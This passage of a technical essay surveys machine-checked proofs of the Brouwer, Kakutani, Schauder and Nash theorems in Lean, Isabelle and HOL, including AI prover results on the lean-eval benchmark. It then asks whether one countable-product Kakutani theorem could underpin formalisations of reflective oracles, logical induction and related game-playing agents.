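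In September 2025, Lyu announced a Lean 4 proof of Brouwer's theorem by a different method in *Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem*. Lyu and Li (2026) extended it to Nash's theorem in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had already proved Nash's theorem in Isabelle, using the library's version of Brouwer's theorem, in *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL*.

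Mathlib itself had no proof of Brouwer's theorem in mid-2026. According to lean-eval's *Schauder fixed-point theorem*, a pull request to add one (36770) was still open, and the library already contained part of Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result that can be used to prove Brouwer's theorem. It is unclear whether the pull request has since been merged. Lean-eval's Brouwer page lists the theorem as missing from Mathlib, but the note is undated and may no longer be accurate.

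| Theorem | System | Date | Who proved it | Kind of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brouwer | HOL Light | 1998–2008 | Harrison | Library |
| Brouwer | Isabelle | 2008 or later | Himmelmann, translating Harrison | Library |
| Brouwer | Coq/Rocq | By mid-2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Brouwer | Lean 3 | By April 2023 | Murphy | Standalone project |
| Brouwer | Lean 4 | September 2025 | Lyu | Standalone project |
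| Brouwer | Lean 4 | By 1 June 2026 | Seed Prover | Benchmark answer |
| Brouwer | Mathlib | Mid-2026 | Open pull request | Merger unconfirmed |
| Kakutani, finite-dimensional | Lean 4 | By 1 June 2026 | Seed Prover | Benchmark answer |
| Schauder | Lean 4 | 26 May to 1 June 2026 | Four AI provers | Benchmark answers |
| Nash | Isabelle | 7 May 2026 | Ramos and colleagues | Shared archive |
| Nash | Lean 4 | 25 May to 2 June 2026 | Four AI provers | Benchmark answers |
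| Nash | Lean 4 | July 2026 (paper) | Lyu and Li | Standalone project |

The table has no row for the Kakutani–Fan theorem, which the original existence proof for reflective oracles cites. lean-eval's *Problems* (June 2026) lists Kakutani's theorem but not this extension. HOL Light, Isabelle or Coq may contain proofs of either theorem that the table omits.

### Counting rooms and doors

Lyu and Li start from Nikolai Ivanov's version of a combinatorial theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf. They apply it to the simplex of lists of n nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. Given a continuous map f from the simplex to itself, they take the grid of points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/l and give each point x one of n colours, where colour i is allowed only if f does not lower the i-th coordinate of x. Every point has an allowed colour because the coordinates of x and of f(x) both sum to 1,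 so f cannot lower all of them.

With n = 2, the simplex is the set of pairs (x, 1 − x), which is the interval from 0 to 1. Let f send x to cos x, and let l = 10. Up to x = 0.7, the cosine is larger than x, so f increases the first coordinate and the point gets colour 1. From 0.8 on, the cosine is smaller than x, and the point gets colour 2. The colour changes between 0.7 and 0.8, and the fixed point, near 0.739, lies in that interval.

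In higher dimensions it is less obvious where all the colours must meet, and Scarf's theorem uses counting to find such a place. For each colour i, order the grid points by their i-th coordinate, with a fixed rule for ties. Let σ be a set of grid points and C a nonempty set of colours. The pair (σ, C) is a cell if no grid point lies, for every colour in C, strictly above the lowest point of σ in that colour's order. (If σ is empty, the pair is always a cell.) A cell is a room if σ and C have the same size, and a door if C has one more element than σ. Removing a point from a room's σ, or adding a colour to its C, gives one of the room's doors, provided the result is a cell.

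Lyu and Li prove that a door without points belongs to exactly one room, and that every other door belongs to exactly two. In the cosine example, each pair of neighbouring grid points, taken with the colour set {1, 2}, is a room. The other two rooms are the point 0 with the colour set {2} and the point 1 with the colour set {1}. Each grid point, taken with both colours, is a door between two of these twelve rooms.

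A room is colourful if its points have exactly the colours in C. To show that one exists, fix a colour, say 2, and look at the doors whose points have every colour in C except that one. Count each door once for every room it belongs to:

- Counting by doors, the door with no points and the colour set {2} contributes 1. The eight grid points from 0 to 0.7 contribute 2 each, for a total of 17.
- Counting by rooms, the end room at 0 and the seven pairs up to {0.6, 0.7} contribute 2 each. The colourful room {0.7, 0.8} contributes 1, and the total is again 17.

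The same holds for any n and any colouring. The first count is odd because exactly one of the relevant doors has no points. In the second count, each colourful room contributes 1 and every other room contributes 0 or 2. The number of colourful rooms is therefore odd, so there is at least one.

### From finer grids to a fixed point

Lyu and Li then let l grow. Within a room, each coordinate varies by less than 2(n + 1)/l, and any coordinate whose colour is not in C is below (n + 1)/l. With three coordinates and l = 1,000, these bounds are 0.008 and 0.004.

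There are only finitely many sets C, so one of them occurs for infinitely many grids. By compactness, some sequence of these colourful rooms converges to a point z. The coordinates of z outside C are zero, so the ones in C sum to 1. For each colour i in C, every room in the sequence contains a point whose i-th coordinate f does not lower, so f(z)ᵢ ≥ zᵢ by continuity. But the coordinates of f(z) also sum to 1, so none can be larger than the corresponding coordinate of z, and f(z) = z.

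Lyu described this proof as constructive. A program can search for a colourful room, but the last step relies on a convergent subsequence that no general algorithm can find. No other proof could remove this limitation entirely, because some computable maps of a square to itself have no computable fixed point. The repository, *Game Theory Formalization in Lean*, lists the axiom of choice among the three axioms the main theorems use.

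### From one simplex to Nash's theorem

In a game, each player's strategy is a point in that player's own simplex. Nash's theorem therefore needs a fixed point in a product of simplices, and Lyu and Li get one by fitting the product into a single larger simplex. In Matching Pennies, let the players choose heads with probabilities s₁ and s₂. The corresponding point of the larger simplex is

$$\left(\tfrac{s_1}{2},\ \tfrac{1-s_1}{2},\ \tfrac{s_2}{2},\ \tfrac{1-s_2}{2}\right)$$

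The projection recovers the strategies by dividing each player's pair of coordinates by its sum. This division fails at points such as (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), where the second sum is zero, so the projection first moves a point towards the centre if either player's sum is too small. It does not move points that came from the product, so embedding a pair of strategies and then projecting it gives the same pair back.

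Let f be any continuous map of the product to itself. Projecting, applying f and embedding again gives a continuous map of the larger simplex to itself. By the theorem already proved, this map has a fixed point x, and the projection of x is a fixed point of f.

For Nash's theorem, f is a map that shifts each player towards better moves. Let σᵢ(a) be the probability with which player i chooses the move a, and let Aᵢ(a) be the player's gain from switching to a, or zero if switching would not help. The new probability is

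$$\frac{\sigma_i(a)+A_i(a)}{1+\sum_b A_i(b)}$$

If the first player in Matching Pennies always chooses heads and the second always chooses tails, the first would gain a dollar by switching to tails. The map changes the first player's strategy to heads or tails with equal probability and leaves the second player's strategy unchanged.

Suppose some player could still gain at a fixed point. The denominator would then be above 1. The player's current payoff is an average over the moves the player uses, so at least one of those moves does no better than the average and has a gain of zero. The map would reduce that move's probability, which is impossible at a fixed point. So no player can gain, and the strategies form an equilibrium.

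The whole development takes 4,768 lines of Lean, including 2,600 for Scarf's theorem. Deriving Brouwer's theorem for a simplex from Scarf's theorem takes another 794, and extending it from one simplex to a product takes 671. A textbook can skip the extension by stating Brouwer's theorem for all compact convex sets. Finding a fixed point in another convex set K requires a similar extra step. One way is to place K inside a large simplex, send each point of the simplex to the nearest point of K, and then apply the original map.

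The project has so far stayed more up to date than Murphy's. The paper describes a version for Lean 4.22, and the current repository compiles with Lean and Mathlib 4.35. An automatic test also checks the main theorems with Nanoda, a checker independent of Lean's own.

### One strategy type for all players

Ramos and colleagues use the same map from strategies to strategies, but they don't need the larger simplex because Isabelle's library has Brouwer's theorem for compact convex sets. They only have to show that the set of strategy profiles is nonempty, compact and convex, and that the map is continuous. Their proof is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a shared collection of Isabelle proofs. They report using OpenAI's Codex with GPT 5.5 to help with the proofs, which Isabelle then checked.

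To make the library theorem easy to apply, they represent a profile as one vector of real numbers, with an entry for each combination of player and move. As a result, all players must have the same finite type of moves, whereas Lyu and Li's theorem lets each player have a different type.

The Isabelle theorem does not directly cover a game in which one player has three moves and another has five. A user can add two copies of an existing move to the shorter list, find an equilibrium, and then add the copies' probabilities to the original's. The argument that this works is easy, but the user would have to prove it formally. The restriction does not matter for the games that Fallenstein and colleagues build from oracle queries, because every player in them has two strategies.

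The two developments also define equilibrium differently. The Isabelle definition requires that no player can gain by switching to a single move, and Lyu and Li's extends this requirement to any mixture of moves. The definitions are equivalent because the payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from its moves, but Lyu and Li had to prove this averaging property as a separate lemma. Translating results between the two developments would also require it.

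Ramos and colleagues cite other work on Nash equilibria in these systems that differs in scope. Stéphane Le Roux, Érik Martin-Dorel and Jan-Georg Smaus proved an existence theorem, in both Coq and Isabelle, for games with finitely many outcomes that derive from win-or-lose games. Alexander Bagnall, Samuel Merten and Gordon Stewart developed a Coq library for algorithmic game theory, which covers mixed equilibria and applications to routing and congestion.

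### AI provers on lean-eval

lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* records which AI provers have solved a set of hard theorems in Lean. The organisers fix the formal statement of each theorem, and a prover has to supply the proof. lean-eval's *Lean Eval*, the benchmark's documentation, explains that a program called comparator tests whether the submission proves the original statement. Lean's own checker and Nanoda must both accept the proof.

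Schauder's theorem extends Brouwer's to compact convex sets in Banach spaces, which are complete spaces with a notion of length and may have infinitely many dimensions. Four provers solved it within a week in 2026. The same four solved Nash's theorem, according to lean-eval's *Nash equilibrium existence theorem*:

| Prover | Schauder | Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Seed Prover (ByteDance) | 26 May | 25 May |
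| An entry under the name Stealth Model | 26 May | 2 June |
| Aleph Prover (Logical Intelligence) | 28 May | 28 May |
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | 1 June | 29 May |

By 1 June, Seed Prover had also proved Brouwer's theorem and the finite-dimensional Kakutani theorem. According to the notes on the Nash problem, a search of the major proof assistants found no earlier formal proof. That was wrong by the time the first solution arrived, because the Isabelle entry had appeared on 7 May.

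Seed Prover led the benchmark at that point with 45 problems. On a later *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, Axiom Prover leads with 264, including Mostow's rigidity theorem, a deep result in geometry. Current provers could therefore probably produce a formal proof of the Kakutani–Fan theorem without much difficulty.

However, a solved problem does not give other users a theorem they can cite. lean-eval's stated aim is to measure whether code is correct, not whether it is readable or reusable. Each submission contains its own supporting lemmas, and under the current rules its author may keep the source private. Schauder's theorem includes Brouwer's as a special case, and Mathlib had neither when the benchmark began, so each of the four proofs must contain an argument strong enough to prove Brouwer's theorem. Acceptance by the benchmark does not add any part of these proofs to Mathlib.

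### The exact statement of Kakutani's theorem

A checked proof also establishes only the statement that someone wrote down. In lean-eval's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem*, K is a subset of `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d)`, which is ℝᵈ for a whole number d. F assigns a subset of ℝᵈ to every point of ℝᵈ. The theorem has these hypotheses:

| Hypothesis in Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `IsCompact K` | K is compact |
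| `Convex ℝ K` | K is convex |
| `K.Nonempty` | K has at least one point |
| `IsUpperHemicontinuous F` | An open set that contains F(x) also contains F(y) for all y near x |
| `∀ x ∈ K, (F x).Nonempty` | F(x) has at least one point, for each x in K |
| `∀ x ∈ K, Convex ℝ (F x)` | F(x) is convex, for each x in K |
| `∀ x ∈ K, IsClosed (F x)` | F(x) is closed, for each x in K |
| `∀ x ∈ K, F x ⊆ K` | F(x) lies inside K, for each x in K |

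The conclusion is `∃ x ∈ K, x ∈ F x`, so some point x of K belongs to F(x). This is a correct version of Kakutani's theorem, but someone who has checked that a graph is closed, as in the proof for reflective oracles, cannot apply it immediately.

The missing step, from a closed graph to upper hemicontinuity, has a short proof on paper. Suppose F has a closed graph on K but is not upper hemicontinuous at x. Then there are an open set V containing F(x) and points xₙ in K converging to x, each with some yₙ in F(xₙ) outside V. Since K is compact, a subsequence of the yₙ converges to some y, and the closed graph puts y in F(x), hence in V. But the complement of V is closed, so y must also lie outside V, which is a contradiction.

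A second, less obvious mismatch is that the hypothesis `IsUpperHemicontinuous F` applies to F on all of ℝᵈ, while the benchmark's version of Brouwer's theorem requires continuity only on K. A user whose map is defined only on K must first extend it. Setting F(x) to the empty set outside K is enough, because F(x) must be nonempty only for x in K, but this also needs a formal proof.

Kakutani's theorem and Brouwer's are equivalent in ordinary mathematics, as Hendtlass notes in *Kakutani's fixed point theorem in constructive mathematics* (2016). But if a proof library has only one of them, its users still have to derive the other. Mathlib had neither in mid-2026. According to lean-eval, searching it for "kakutani" found only the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, a different result, about representing linear functionals by measures.

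The meaning of an unchanged statement may still change if the library changes a definition it depends on. The lean-eval benchmark supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. It automatically tests that every statement compiles with both, but it does not check whether the statement means the same thing in each, so someone has to reread the statements to find out.

This theorem requires K to lie in ℝᵈ, however its other hypotheses are worded. It does not apply directly to the tables in the original existence proof for reflective oracles, because those tables have infinitely many entries.

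## Whether one library theorem could serve both theories

The tables have infinitely many entries, but only countably many, because there are only countably many machines and queries. A natural candidate for a shared library theorem is therefore Kakutani's theorem on a countable product of real lines. Let ι be a countable set of labels, and let K be a nonempty, compact, convex set of functions from ι to the real numbers, where convergence means convergence at each label. The conditions on the set-valued map F and the conclusion are the same as in finite dimensions. In Lean, the statement might look like this:

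```
theorem kakutani_countable {ι : Type*} [Countable ι]
  {K : Set (ι → ℝ)}
  (hcompact : IsCompact K) (hconvex : Convex ℝ K)
  (hne : K.Nonempty)
  (F : (ι → ℝ) → Set (ι → ℝ))
  (hF : ∀ x ∈ K, (F x).Nonempty ∧ Convex ℝ (F x) ∧ F x ⊆ K)
  (hgraph : IsClosed {p : (ι → ℝ) × (ι → ℝ) |
    p.1 ∈ K ∧ p.2 ∈ F p.1}) :
  ∃ x ∈ K, x ∈ F x
```

The label set may be finite, and its elements can be machines, queries or sentences, so a user doesn't have to number them first. The hypothesis `hgraph` is the closed-graph condition in the form that the oracle proof establishes, and it doesn't restrict F outside K. This avoids both mismatches in the benchmark's finite-dimensional version.

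### Two derivations

For reflective oracles, ι consists of all queries and all machines, K is the set of all functions from ι to [0,1], and F is the map f with its one-step rules. The existence proof already checks every hypothesis of the theorem in this form. The theorem gives a fixed point, and the induction on the number of steps turns it into an oracle. With three or more output symbols, K is the part of the product in which each machine's probabilities sum to 1, so the theorem should cover every compact convex K, not only the cube.

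For logical induction, ι is the finite set S′ of sentences that the day's strategy trades, and K is the cube of price lists. Let F(V) = {fix(V)}. This set is nonempty and convex. If Vₙ converges to V and fix(Vₙ) converges to U, then U = fix(V) because fix is continuous, so the graph of F is closed. The theorem gives a V in F(V), so V = fix(V). The rest of the proof of the Fixed Point Lemma shows that the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0.

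This second derivation uses a set-valued theorem where Brouwer's would do. The extra strength becomes useful if traders may be discontinuous. For example, a trader could name a set T(V) of acceptable orders at each price list, where *Logical Induction* requires a single order that varies continuously with the prices. Suppose these sets are nonempty and convex, stay within fixed bounds, and have a closed graph. Adding orders to prices and cutting off at 0 and 1 no longer works, because cutting off can bend a straight segment into a path with a corner, which is not convex. But one can treat the prices V and the order t as a single point and use the map

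$$F(V,t)=\Bigl\{V'\in[0,1]^{S'} : \textstyle\sum_\varphi t(\varphi)V'(\varphi)\ \text{is as large as possible}\Bigr\}\times T(V)$$

At a fixed point, t is an acceptable order at prices V, and no point of the cube gives the shares in t a higher total value than V does. Every world is a corner of the cube, so the order makes no profit in any world.

No price works for the trader that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or above. If it instead accepts any order between −1 and 1 at exactly 50 cents, the map has one fixed point, a price of 50 cents and an order of zero. The algorithm would still need a new argument for its search, because it relies on prices near the fixed point being almost as good, and at 49.9 cents this trader still buys a whole share.

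### Proving the candidate theorem

Mathlib already has one fixed-point theorem for metric spaces, as lean-eval notes. This is Banach's theorem, which applies to maps that bring any two points closer together by at least some fixed factor. It doesn't help here, because the first trader in the table of price maps produces the map from p to 1 − p, which keeps all distances the same, and the oracle map sends the liar machine's entries round in a cycle.

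Schauder's theorem is closer, but it requires a Banach space, and no norm on the space of all infinite sequences gives convergence in each coordinate separately. Scaling the coordinates gets around this. Send the sequence (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) in the countable cube to

$$\left(\tfrac{x_1}{2},\ \tfrac{x_2}{4},\ \tfrac{x_3}{8},\ \ldots\right)$$

The squares of these numbers add up to at most 1/3, so the result lies in the Hilbert space of sequences whose squares have a finite sum. Late coordinates hardly matter there. If two tables differ by at most 0.001 in each of their first ten entries, their images are less than 0.001 apart, whatever the other entries are. Convergence in each coordinate thus becomes convergence in distance, and the scaled cube is compact. It is also convex, because scaling is linear. (For a general K, one also divides each coordinate by a bound on its size.)

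With this embedding, Schauder's theorem gives a fixed point for every continuous map from the tables to themselves. The theorem covers the lemma in logical induction, but not the oracle's threshold rule, which is set-valued. One could again replace the jump at p with a ramp from p − 1/n to p + 1/n, but without cutting the tables down to finitely many entries. For the machine N, which returns 1 − O(N, 0.3), a ramp with n = 10 gives an output probability of 0.333 and an oracle that answers 1 with probability 0.667. With n = 100, these probabilities are 0.304 and 0.696, and they tend to 0.3 and 0.7 as n grows. But every set-valued application would then need its own limiting argument.

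It is better to take the limit once, inside the library, and Brouwer's theorem is enough for that. Work in the Hilbert space. For each n, pick finitely many points x₁, …, xₘ of K such that every point of K is less than 1/n from one of them, and pick some yᵢ in each F(xᵢ). Give yᵢ the weight

$$w_i(x)=\frac{\max(0,\ 1/n-\lVert x-x_i\rVert)}{\sum_j\max(0,\ 1/n-\lVert x-x_j\rVert)}$$

The lists λ of m nonnegative numbers that sum to 1 form a simplex. Let z = λ₁y₁ + … + λₘyₘ. The map from λ to the list of weights wᵢ(z) is continuous and takes the simplex to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. At the fixed point, z is an average of those yᵢ whose xᵢ lie within 1/n of z.

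As n grows, a subsequence of these points z converges to some z* in K. The xᵢ with positive weight also approach z*, so by the closed graph and compactness, the corresponding yᵢ eventually all lie within any given ε of F(z*). The set of points within ε of a convex set is convex, so the averages z eventually lie within ε of F(z*) too. Since ε is arbitrary and F(z*) is closed, z* belongs to F(z*).

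Lyu and Li's Lean proof of Brouwer's theorem covers this kind of simplex, so their extension to products of simplices is unnecessary here. Only the embedding and the limiting argument remain, and they look like a modest project compared with the proof of Brouwer's theorem.

### What else each formal proof would need

The existence of a reflective oracle can be proved without tapes or a definition of "computable", because the rules for eval′ use only what a machine does in its next step. A formal proof could begin with any countable set of states and a function that gives each state's next step, which is to halt with an output, move to another state, flip a coin between two states, or query the oracle and move to one of two states.

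Those definitions become necessary for the grain of truth results. Writing programs that query the oracle about themselves requires Kleene's theorem for machines with an oracle. The results also require an enumeration of the machines and the completions that turn each machine into a strategy. Wyeth and colleagues use four levels of computability, extend semimeasures from finite strings to sets of infinite sequences, and require encodings from which a machine can recover each action and observation. A formal proof has to carry the encoding through every construction, even where one sentence would be enough in a paper.

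The Fixed Point Lemma in logical induction likewise requires only a continuous function on a cube. The logical induction criterion requires much more, including a formal language of sentences and a definition of polynomial time. The algorithm also needs a proof that its search, its budgets and its sum over traders are computable. One sensible approach would be to prove first that, for any given sequence of traders, there is a market they cannot exploit, and to deal with computability afterwards.

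| Component | Reflective oracles and their agents | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | Set-valued map, countably many coordinates | Continuous map, finitely many coordinates |
| Programs | Coin-flipping machines with an oracle | Ordinary programs with polynomial time limits |
| Enumeration | All machines, with the oracle completing their outputs | All pairs of a program and a polynomial |
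| Probability | Semimeasures and measures on infinite histories | Prices and finite sums |
| Logic | None | Sentences, possible worlds and a deductive process |
| Control of losses | None | A budget for each trader |
| Choice of actions | Discounted value, best replies, Thompson sampling | None |

Besides using a fixed point, both theories assign weights to an infinite list of programs. AIXI starts from Solomonoff's universal semimeasure M, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limiting probabilities dominate M. A library with a good treatment of M would save work in both theories, perhaps more than the fixed-point theorem would.

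### What proof libraries already contain

Parts of that treatment exist. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) presents a HOL4 formalization of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Elliot Catt, who later proposed Self-AIXI with Hutter and others, wrote the formalization with Michael Norrish. It includes the invariance theorem, by which changing the universal machine changes the complexity by at most a constant, and the Kraft inequality, by which the weights 2^(−ℓ(p)) sum to at most 1 when no program is the beginning of another. The thesis also discusses AIXI at length, but the formal proofs concern complexity.

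A larger project, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, builds on Mathlib and covers selected results from a standard textbook. Its overview lists algorithmic probability, Solomonoff induction, complexity relative to an oracle, and Solomonoff prediction of selected bits, the topic on which Kusum compared M with the oracle-based predictor. The library probably contains M in some form, because the overview mentions the a priori probability of a prefix, the textbook's term for essentially the same object, though it does not use the name "universal semimeasure". The library's definition may or may not suit agents that also take actions.

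Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean* proves that Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning, two standard algorithms an agent can use to estimate how much reward to expect, converge in a finite Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. AIXI and its successors condition on the whole history and average over infinitely many environments, so these theorems don't apply to them. Zhang also uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to construct a probability measure on infinite sequences of states, which is closer to what a formalization of AIXI would need.

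Two other Lean projects have titles that sound relevant, but they cover different subjects. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes thirteen results about language-model agents that reuse feedback from earlier tasks. "Reflective" refers to that feedback, not to an oracle. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) deals with ordinary deterministic oracles. One of its files checks that an approximation can converge even though no algorithm can bound when it will stop changing, which is also true for limit-computable reflective oracles. The approximation in that file changes at most once.

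Four searches in December 2026, two of preprints and two of the wider web, found no machine-checked version of AIXI, reflective oracles or logical induction. They could easily have missed a small project, because the search for logical induction returned mostly pages about ordinary mathematical induction, and none of the four covered the Isabelle archive, Rocq or GitHub separately.

### How much the shared theorem would carry

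The candidate theorem would apply beyond the two theories. For the truth predicate of Christiano and his co-authors, there is one coordinate per sentence, and K is the set of coherent assignments. The theorem also fits Kosoy's forecaster. If there are finitely many possible observations at each step, a probability measure on infinite sequences can be written as a list of probabilities for all finite strings, where each string's probability is the sum of those of its one-step extensions. Such lists form a compact convex set in a countable product. There is also demand outside the theory of agents, since lean-eval reports that researchers on partial differential equations want Schauder's theorem and its relatives in Mathlib.

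A shared theorem would also make it harder to skip a hypothesis. Someone who mapped each candidate oracle to the set of behaviours an oracle could produce would be unable to prove `hF`, because that set need not be convex. Writing ≤ for < in the reflection principle would likewise block the proof of `hgraph`.

But the mistakes that researchers have found in this literature are in the arguments around Kakutani's theorem. Leike and colleagues' 2016 paper applied Kalai and Lehrer's theorem without constructing the class of strategies it requires, and its search for a limit-computable oracle subtracted too little from each probability. Formalizing these arguments might have caught the mistakes, but a formal Kakutani theorem would not have. By working through whole proofs, the Lean project on algorithmic information theory found a counterexample to a lemma in one published proof and an apparent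 gap in another.

The shared step is also short. In *Logical Induction*, the Fixed Point Lemma and the search for prices take up about two pages, while the appendix of further proofs takes up almost fifty. Most of that appendix derives properties from the criterion and would be the same if the market were constructed differently.

There is also no common lemma that carries results from one theory to the other. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of programs that never halt and that an efficient program can list. They prove that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth program halting within f(n) steps tends to zero. Reflective oracles have no counterpart to this theorem, because their definition allows an oracle to assign a program that never halts any probability of outputting 1. Logical inductors and reflective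 oracles both come from Kakutani-type fixed points, but their defining conditions have little in common.

### A market built from an oracle

*Bounded Oracle Induction* connects the two theories directly. It starts from the observation that Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's, so someone could have discovered logical induction through reflective oracles. According to the post, the obvious translation, in which traders repeatedly query the oracle for market prices, yields nothing new. The post then designs a market from scratch around a bounded reflective oracle, which covers only machines with limited running time.

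The market is a program that outputs a random string of bits, and each string describes a possible world. On each day it draws a trader and a budget at random, with smaller weights for larger budgets. The trader, which may query the oracle about the market, names a condition that it expects the true world to meet. The program then uses the oracle to draw a string from its own output distribution, restricted to strings that meet this condition. (Now and then it outputs a uniformly random string instead, so that no world gets probability zero.)

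Suppose traders with 30 percent of the weight insist on φ, traders with 10 percent insist on its negation, and the remaining 60 percent name no condition and so copy the market. Ignoring the occasional random string, the market's probability P for φ must satisfy

$$P = 0.3 + 0.6\,P$$

so P = 0.75. Each trader stakes a dollar. If x is the true world, the trader receives T(x)/P(x) dollars, where T(x) and P(x) are the probabilities that the trader and the market gave to x. When φ is true, those who insisted on it get $1.33, their opponents get nothing, and those who copied the market get their dollar back. The weighted average is exactly $1, so the traders as a whole gain nothing. In logical induction, the Fixed Point Lemma and a search ensure this. Here it follows from the consistency of the oracle's answers.

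The post states that no trader within the time limit can exploit this market, and a companion post, *Oracle Induction Proofs*, contains the proofs. Whether the market has all the properties of a logical inductor depends on a conjecture. A trade in the original market translates into the new one only if it can't lose more than a dollar in a day, and at least two of the proofs in *Logical Induction* use traders that break this limit. The post conjectures that other traders could replace them in those proofs. It also conjectures that some markets meet one of the two criteria and fail the other.

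A result does carry over here, but the useful lemma is the existence of the oracle rather than Kakutani's theorem. A library meant to connect the theories might do better to state oracle existence for abstract countable systems of states and derive both the agents and this kind of market from it.

### Logical inductors in games

If behaviour depended mainly on the shared fixed-point theorem, logical inductors that play games should reach much the same outcomes as players with a reflective oracle. The closest result is in *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of moves such that a player who learns only their own move in the combination has no reason to choose a different one. Traffic lights are the usual example. Drivers do best to go on green and stop on red, and none of them randomises independently.

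The proof adapts a 1997 argument by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra about calibrated forecasters, whose 70 percent predictions come true 70 percent of the time. In a repeated game, each inductor predicts the others' moves and chooses a best reply, apart from occasional experiments. Calibration ensures that, across rounds with the same forecast, the frequencies of the others' moves match that forecast. In Matching Pennies, for example, the player who wants to match might choose heads in a set of rounds where the forecast of heads is 60 percent in half and 80 percent in the rest. The opponent then plays heads in about 70 percent of those rounds, and heads is still the best reply. In general, the beliefs that make a move optimal form a convex set, so their average makes it optimal too. Applied to every player and every move, this gives a correlated equilibrium.

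The argument uses calibration, which every logical inductor has, and does not depend on how the market's prices were found. The groups still need blurred edges, because traders must be continuous and so cannot respond to a sharp boundary between forecasts.

The theorem also needs to assume that a player's own move gives no information about what the others will do. This fails in the post's example, where an inductor plays Matching Pennies against a much stronger one that can simulate its choices, except when it experiments. Suppose the weaker player gets a dollar if the choices differ, one cent if both are heads, and nothing if both are tails. At the Nash equilibrium it would get about 50 cents a round. But the opponent matches every move it can predict, and the experiments become ever rarer, so the weaker player settles on heads and gets one cent a round. Constant heads is neither a Nash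 nor a correlated equilibrium. This can't happen to players who share a reflective oracle, because none of them can predict another's random tie-break.

Even when the assumption holds, the outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium of the single round. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each prefers the other to swerve. Early traders might lead one inductor to go straight on even days and the other on odd days. Each would then learn to swerve on the days the other goes straight, and the pattern would continue after those traders ran out of money. The post presents this as plausible but doesn't prove it. A commenter asked whether the assumption about independent moves can be proved in any non-trivial case, such as identical players.

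Prediction alone doesn't tell an agent how to choose, either. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note that maximising expected reward with a logical inductor's probabilities fails, because it requires judging what would have happened after actions the agent doesn't take. Random experiments fix this, but they are unwilling to require rational agents to randomise. Their alternative borrows the idea of competing, budgeted strategies from logical induction but doesn't use a fixed point.

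In each round, a set of hypotheses bid for control of the agent. Each recommends an action and promises a reward. The highest bidder pays what it promised and collects what the action earns, and every hypothesis gets a small allowance so it can keep bidding. Suppose one option pays 50 cents, and another pays a dollar if the agent is going to choose the first option and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both would contradict itself, like the players who predict each other in Matching Pennies. In the auction, a hypothesis that recommends the second option and promises 90 cents loses 90 cents whenever it wins, and soon has too little money to win often. The agent learns to take the 50 cents almost every time. It never has to work out what the other option would have paid, so there is no circular prediction for a fixed-point theorem to resolve.

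These agents behave differently from Bayesian players with a reflective oracle. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of them can converge arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than they could guarantee with a fixed move. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player can guarantee 1 per round by defecting, so steady cooperation, which gives each player 3, is possible even though the agents care only about the present round. In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, players who care only about the present round always defect. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build their agents from logical inductors that randomise. If so, two theories that can use the same library theorem for their fixed points would disagree about whether such players can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.
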